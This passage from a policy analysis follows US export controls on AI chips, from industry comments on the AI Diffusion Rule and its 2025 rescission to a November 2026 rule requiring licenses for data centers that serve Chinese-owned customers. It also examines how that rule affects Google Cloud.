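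The smuggling examples in Anthropic's comment vary in quality. Singaporean prosecutors were pursuing a fraud case over $390 million worth of servers, which Anthropic linked to the Chinese AI developer DeepSeek. That would be smuggling on a scale that matters for AI. Another case involved 53,000 chips worth $12 million, or about $230 each. These cannot have been leading AI chips, since Anthropic's own figures put an H100 at more than $23,000. A third case, in which processors were hidden in a fake pregnancy belly, involved Intel processors for ordinary computers. The last two cases show that smugglers are inventive, but they are weak evidence of how much AI computing power reached China.

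Anthropic also defended the limits on foreign data centers, which Google and Oracle had the most reason to dislike. Some governments were offering American companies large sums and plenty of energy to build abroad. There were not enough chips or electrical parts to build everywhere, so each large foreign project could mean one fewer in the United States. Anthropic warned that within three to five years the country might come to depend on foreign data centers, much as it had come to depend on foreign chip factories. The argument weakens if the supply of chips and parts catches up, because a foreign data center then need not replace an American one.

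The main disagreement with the industry was over what Tier 2 countries would do if they could not buy enough American chips. TechNet and Oracle expected them to turn to China. Anthropic replied that Huawei's new Ascend 910C performed only half as many calculations per watt as Nvidia's GB200, and that only a fifth of the earlier 910B chips were made without defects. Chinese software was also years behind. If that was right, a country that reached its cap would have had no good Chinese substitute for a large cluster, at least for the three years the caps covered. Over the longer term the industry's worry is more convincing, because buyers who cannot get enough American chips have a reason to help pay for an alternative.

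Anthropic asked the government not to pause the Diffusion Rule while revising it. Chinese companies had already ordered $16 billion worth of Nvidia's H20, a weaker chip made for the Chinese market, before the United States restricted it in April. Anthropic expected them to place similar orders during any delay. It was open to changes, including letting countries with secure data centers move to a higher tier. Like Google, it wanted more resources for BIS.

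Anthropic had its own interests in the rule, which would have held back its Chinese competitors and encouraged its suppliers to build in the United States. Because Anthropic sold neither chips nor foreign data centers, most of the cost would have fallen on other companies, including Google.

In its *Comment on the Bureau of Industry and Security's Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a research organization, called for a "strong, streamlined successor" instead of defending the rule as written. It agreed that smuggling was undermining the controls and said they had also failed in Taiwan, where the manufacturer TSMC had reportedly made enough parts for a million Ascend 910C chips despite sanctions on Huawei. That figure weakens Anthropic's claim that Chinese chips would stay scarce, although China's own demand might absorb them.

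IAPS suggested "location verification", technology that would let officials check where an exported chip is without visiting it. This could partly replace the rule's inspections and chip counts. IAPS wanted importing countries, including allies, to uphold American controls or face strict limits on purchases. It was also concerned about the theft of models stored abroad, because a thief who copies a trained model avoids the cost of training it.

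### The announcement of May 13

BIS announced on May 13, 2025, that it would rescind the rule (Crowell & Moring, *BIS Rescinds Biden Administration's AI Diffusion Export Control Rule*, 2025). Companies had been due to comply from May 15. BIS told its staff not to enforce the rule in the meantime and said a replacement would follow, but did not publish one. The guidance it issued on May 13 dealt with narrower risks.

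BIS justified the withdrawal by saying that the rule would burden industry unnecessarily, according to Mondaq's *BIS Reverses Course on AI Diffusion Rule*. Kharon, a company that researches sanctions and export risks, reports that BIS also said the rule would have "stifled American innovation" and damaged relations with dozens of countries by "downgrading them to second-tier status". BIS did not publish an estimate of the harms it described or explain how it would deal with the smuggling that the rule was meant to stop.

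The AI Diffusion Rule remained in the Code of Federal Regulations after the announcement because the Commerce Department had not taken the formal steps needed to rescind it. In November 2025 Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, whether the press release counted as a rule. Agencies must send new rules to Congress, which can vote to overturn them. Pillsbury, a law firm, reports that GAO decided it was too early to review the planned repeal but found that the order not to enforce the Diffusion Rule was itself a rule, which BIS had not sent to Congress.

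### What ended the rule

BIS's reasons for withdrawing the rule closely matched the industry's complaints, and its concern about burdens resembled Google's. But the timing suggests that lobbying alone was not enough to end the rule. The Biden administration published it even though Oracle had already made its main arguments publicly, and the Trump administration withdrew it after hearing much the same arguments.

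The new administration had other reasons to be receptive. President Trump had revoked Biden's main order on AI on his first day in office. Export Compliance Daily notes that Jeffrey Kessler, who became head of BIS, had expressed reservations about the Diffusion Rule in February, before Google sent its response. Senate Republicans also criticized the rule.

The administration did not simply do what technology companies asked. It restricted Nvidia's H20 in April, while Nvidia was lobbying against tighter controls. Google, Microsoft, TechNet and Anthropic all asked for a better-funded BIS, but the administration decided to cut the agency's budget by 10.5%. Most of the companies had asked for changes to the rule, but BIS stopped enforcing the entire rule before it had a replacement.

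Foreign objections probably mattered too. The rule had split the European Union, with Germany in Tier 1 and Poland in Tier 2, and EU officials were among its critics. On May 9 DIGITALEUROPE (2025), a European technology trade association, told BIS that American and European companies depended on each other and that both sides had to remain reliable partners. BIS cited damage to diplomatic relations as one reason for the withdrawal, but companies also made that argument, so the announcement does not show whether officials were responding to governments or to firms.

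The administration may also have withdrawn the rule to ease chip sales to the Gulf. On the day of the announcement, President Trump began a visit to Saudi Arabia, and Nvidia said it would sell 18,000 of its GB300 chips to Humain, a state-owned Saudi company. By the CSIS calculation, ordinary licenses would have allowed the whole country about 13,200 such chips through 2027. The United States could have approved the sale under the rule by doubling the Saudi cap or granting a national authorization, but dropping the rule was simpler and removed a limit on later, larger sales. Google may have had an interest in the withdrawal too, since it was reportedly considering data centers in Saudi Arabia that would have been far too large for the single-country limit.

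The change of administration is the best-supported explanation for the withdrawal, because one administration issued the rule and the next abandoned it. Industry pressure probably affected how quickly and completely BIS acted, and it supplied much of the public justification. Google contributed to that pressure, but nothing in the public record shows that its contribution was decisive or even unusually large. The lobbying forms do not break down spending by issue, and they might not include a private conversation between an executive and the president. BIS has not published the internal discussions that would show which objections changed officials' minds.

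## Controls on cloud access after the rule

The AI Diffusion Rule stayed in the regulations, unenforced, for eighteen months after May 2025, while the Commerce Department drafted and dropped a replacement and Congress worked on a bill about rented chips. A new interim final rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 removed most of the AI Diffusion Rule and required licenses for chips in data centers that serve Chinese companies. For Google Cloud, the main question became who rents its foreign chips, whereas the old rule had mostly regulated how many it kept in each country.

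### The guidance of May 13, 2025

US export controls had long excluded renting out computers over a network. BIS took that position on cloud computing in 2009 and repeated it in 2014, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A foreign customer could use a computer remotely as long as they received no controlled hardware, code or technology.

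On the day it abandoned the AI Diffusion Rule, BIS published guidance that narrowed this freedom a little. Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* (2025) lists three activities that might need a license. The first was supplying advanced chips to anyone who would use them to train AI models for a party headquartered in China or another arms-embargoed country. The second was redirecting chips already abroad to that use. The third was any "support" for such training by an American person or company, which mattered most to cloud providers because it could apply even when no chips were shipped. Reed Smith notes that the policy also applied when the training ran through a third-party cloud.

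All of this applied only if the company knew the model would be used for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. Training an ordinary chatbot for a Chinese company was still allowed. A provider that sees only bills and hardware readings would seldom know that a model was meant for an intelligence service, so the guidance probably stopped few rentals. BIS did warn companies against "self-blinding", or choosing not to learn inconvenient facts. It also told chip sellers to look harder at customers that were cloud providers and at any data center above 10 megawatts.

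### The abandoned replacement

The Commerce Department sent a draft replacement for the AI Diffusion Rule to other agencies in late February 2026. The draft would have required companies to get American permission for virtually all exports of AI chips, to any country, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Mulls Requiring Permits for Global Nvidia, AMD AI Chip Sales* (2026). The AI Diffusion Rule had started from the same requirement. The department withdrew the draft on March 13 without giving a reason, Freifeld (2026) reported for Reuters in *US Commerce Department withdraws planned rule on AI chip exports*. An official told Bloomberg Government that all discussions of the draft had been preliminary (*US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits*, 2026).

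The old text caused confusion. A copy of the regulations on CustomsMobile, a website for importers, still contained the 25% limit on foreign computing power on August 26, 2026. Since November 2023, exporters had also needed a license to send advanced chips to any company with a Chinese parent, wherever that company was. The AI Diffusion Rule had moved this requirement into its own worldwide one, which BIS was not enforcing, so exporters could not tell whether the 2023 requirement still applied. BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), dated May 31, confirmed that it did.

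That guidance covered who receives chips. The Malaysian subsidiary of a Chinese company needed a license to import H100s, but it could rent them from a nearby data center.

### The Remote Access Security Act

Congress had been working separately on the rental problem. Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act to Limit Adversaries Remote Access* (2026) reports that the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act by 369 votes to 22 on January 12, 2026. The bill would let BIS require licenses for remote access to controlled goods and penalize companies that did not obtain them. According to Baker McKenzie's *US House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026), the bill's test is whether the use "could pose a serious risk" to national security or foreign policy.

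Supporters want to close what they see as a large loophole. IAPS's *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* cites reports that Chinese companies may rent the equivalent of 670,000 H100s, which would raise China's access to advanced AI compute by about 60%. IAPS also thinks BIS needs clearer legal authority, because the agency has said in its own opinions that cloud services are not exports.

The House and Senate versions of the Act differ in which cloud services they cover. The Senate bill, which Senators McCormick and Wyden introduced in December 2025, covers only the rental of basic computing infrastructure. A Chinese company could avoid it by training a model on a managed platform, where the provider runs more of the software. IAPS wants the Senate to include those platforms. The House version seems to extend to finished software, which could let BIS control foreign access to AI models themselves,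 including Google's Gemini. Google has lobbied on the Act, but its disclosure forms do not show its position.

The Act had not become law by December 5, 2026, but the annual defense bill may serve part of its purpose. *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (Political Wire, 2026) quotes a Politico report that the chair of the Senate Banking Committee now supports adding several chip measures to the bill. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that one of them, the AI Overwatch Act, includes language on Chinese companies' remote use of chips in foreign data centers.

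### What the November 2026 rule removed and kept

BIS announced its new rule in mid-November without waiting for Congress. According to BIS (2026), the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule. In *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026), a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations said this was unprecedented in their experience.

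Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) is the fullest public analysis of the interim final rule. The interim final rule abolished the export classification for AI model weights and several of the AI Diffusion Rule's license exceptions. BIS also replaced the worldwide license requirement with the earlier one, which covered arms-embargoed countries and some others, including much of the Middle East. Google therefore no longer needs a universal authorization to send chips to India, for example, and there is no percentage cap on how many it may keep there. Chips for a data center in Saudi Arabia would still need a license, as they did before 2025.

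BIS kept an exception for chip manufacturing. It also kept its worldwide control over foreign-made chips that depend on American technology, so a TPU made in Taiwan can need an American license even if it never passes through the United States.

### The new control on data centers

The new control works through the chips, which BIS clearly has the power to regulate. A company needs a license to export an advanced chip, or to move it between or within foreign countries, if it knows that a data center will use the chip to provide "significant" compute to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or another arms-embargoed country. Significant means more than 12,000,000 TPP, the government's measure of chip performance. An H100 has about 15,800, so the limit is

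12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 H100s.

The same limit is about 200 of Nvidia's newer GB300s, by the conversion CSIS used for the old country caps. It applies to any kind of computing, including inference, whereas the AI Diffusion Rule restricted only the training of very large models for such customers. The limit's only exception is for commercial recommendation systems, such as those that choose videos on social media or products in an online shop.

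BIS counts data centers together if they share resources, balance workloads and copy data as a unified whole, so a provider cannot avoid the limit by spreading a customer's computing over several connected buildings. Morrison Foerster suggests that operators consider separating the machines that serve Chinese customers from the rest. It is less clear whether the limit applies to all of a provider's Chinese customers combined or to each one separately. Morrison Foerster describes a total for "companies", while Wiley describes computing power for "an entity". The cautious reading is that the limit applies to the combined total.

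The control also covers later changes of use. If a provider installs chips in Japan for local banks and a year later rents 1,000 of them to a Chinese company, it needs a license for the change, even though it needed none for the original shipment. This applies even if somebody else imported the chips. Foreign-made servers are covered too, because BIS does not give them the usual exemption for products with only a small share of American content.

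Data centers already serving such customers above the limit have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a license. Those that continue without one may "face future export restrictions".

### Five countries with extra license requirements

A separate part of the rule requires a license to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever the final customers are. The government thinks chips are more likely than normal to be diverted from these countries. Shipments to qualifying companies with American headquarters are exempt if the exporter reports them. Stan says the reports are monthly.

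The exclusion gives Google an advantage over local competitors. A Malaysian cloud company must apply for a license before it can import Nvidia chips, while Google only has to report a shipment of its own TPUs to a neighboring site. Unlike the AI Diffusion Rule's universal authorization, the exclusion does not cap the share of a company's chips that may be kept in one country.

### Which Google customers and sites are affected

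Like the AI Diffusion Rule, the controls cover TPUs above the performance thresholds as well as Nvidia's chips. The table shows how the rule, as it stood on December 5, 2026, would apply to hypothetical cases in which Google has no other Chinese customers at the sites involved.

| What Google does | Does it need a license? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Sends TPUs to its own data center in Singapore for local customers | No, but it must report the shipment | Exclusion for American companies |
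| Rents 1,000 H100s in Singapore to the local subsidiary of a Chinese company | Yes | 15.8 million TPP, and the parent is Chinese |
| Rents the same customer 400 H100s in Tokyo and 400 in Osaka | Yes, if the sites are linked | 12.6 million TPP together |
| Rents the same customer 1,000 H100s in Iowa | Apparently not | The chips never leave the United States |
| Sells TPUs to a Malaysian company for its own data center | Yes | Malaysia is one of the five countries |

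The new control applies to exports and to movements or changes of use abroad, so it does not cover a chip that stays in a data center in Iowa. Wiley concludes that the rule narrows BIS's old position on cloud access without entirely reversing it. A Chinese company can therefore probably still rent a large cluster from Google Cloud inside the United States, unless Google knows that the work is for weapons or military intelligence. The customer checks that the Commerce Department proposed in January 2024 would have covered that rental, and the Remote Access Security Act could also cover it. It is unclear whether machines in the United States count toward the 12,000,000 TPP limit when they are linked to a foreign site. If they do, a provider that runs its network as one system could reach the limit with only a few chips abroad.

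For foreign sites, Google has to find out who ultimately owns its larger customers. The test is where the ultimate parent company is headquartered, so a billing address in Singapore is not enough. The rule, as quoted in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026), requires "robust due diligence" that includes direct and indirect ownership or control. Google must also consider who the customer is working for, because the control covers compute provided "to or for" a Chinese company. A reseller or a small AI developer with a Chinese client could bring Google over the limit.

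As of December 5, 2026, Google had made no known public statement about the November rule. It is also not public whether Google rents enough foreign chips to any Chinese company to need a license by February.

### Objections and replies

Morrison Foerster names the threshold and the method of adding up linked sites as the main subjects for industry comments. The threshold is low for the rule's stated purpose of stopping China from training leading models. At the efficiency that Heim and colleagues assumed in 2024, 760 H100s would need about twelve years to perform 10²⁶ operations. But a high threshold would be easy to evade, because a customer could rent moderate clusters from many providers. Hacking and surveillance, which the Senate's bill mentions, are also concerns, and a finished model can do such work on far fewer chips than it took to train. Even the low threshold would not catch a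 company that ran copies of one model in many unconnected data centers and stayed below the limit in each.

The knowledge requirement creates problems for both providers, who have to investigate ownership, and BIS, which has to show that a provider knew about a Chinese parent or chose not to look. Ownership can be hard to establish. US officials suspect a company called Megaspeed of passing Nvidia chips to China, and in reports on the rule both published on November 16, Stan calls it a Singapore company and Johnson calls it Chinese. Supporters of strict controls can reply that the duty to investigate exists because shell companies are common. That is a reasonable answer for customers who rent hundreds of chips, since there are few of them and each pays enough to justify a careful check.

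Enforcement is the weaker point. Bureaucracy Times' *Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries, but Enforcement Questions Remain* (2026), from a small news site, questions BIS's capacity to enforce the controls and points to the cost of compliance. BIS already had too few inspectors to find missing chips, and checking who rents a chip is harder than checking where it is. The government is responding partly by pressuring other countries, saying it may restrict imports from places that tolerate evasion or add license requirements. According to Faisal, Nvidia announced on November 30 that specialized AI clouds outside the United States must install software that can track its chips for government audits. The software does not cover TPUs, and knowing where a chip is does not show who is using it.

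In 2025, Anthropic argued for a worldwide requirement because smugglers can move to a country that is not on the list. The same argument could also be made against the choice of five countries. BIS can add countries later, and the control on data centers already applies everywhere, but a shell company in an unlisted country can now order chips without a license review if the seller does not know about its Chinese owner or customers.

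Morrison Foerster also calls the rule's statements about the legality of earlier data centers that served Chinese companies "contestable". A provider that relied on the 2009 and 2014 opinions had good reason to think that such rentals were legal. The public can comment until January 19, 2027, which leaves BIS 29 days to change the rule before existing providers must have their licenses.
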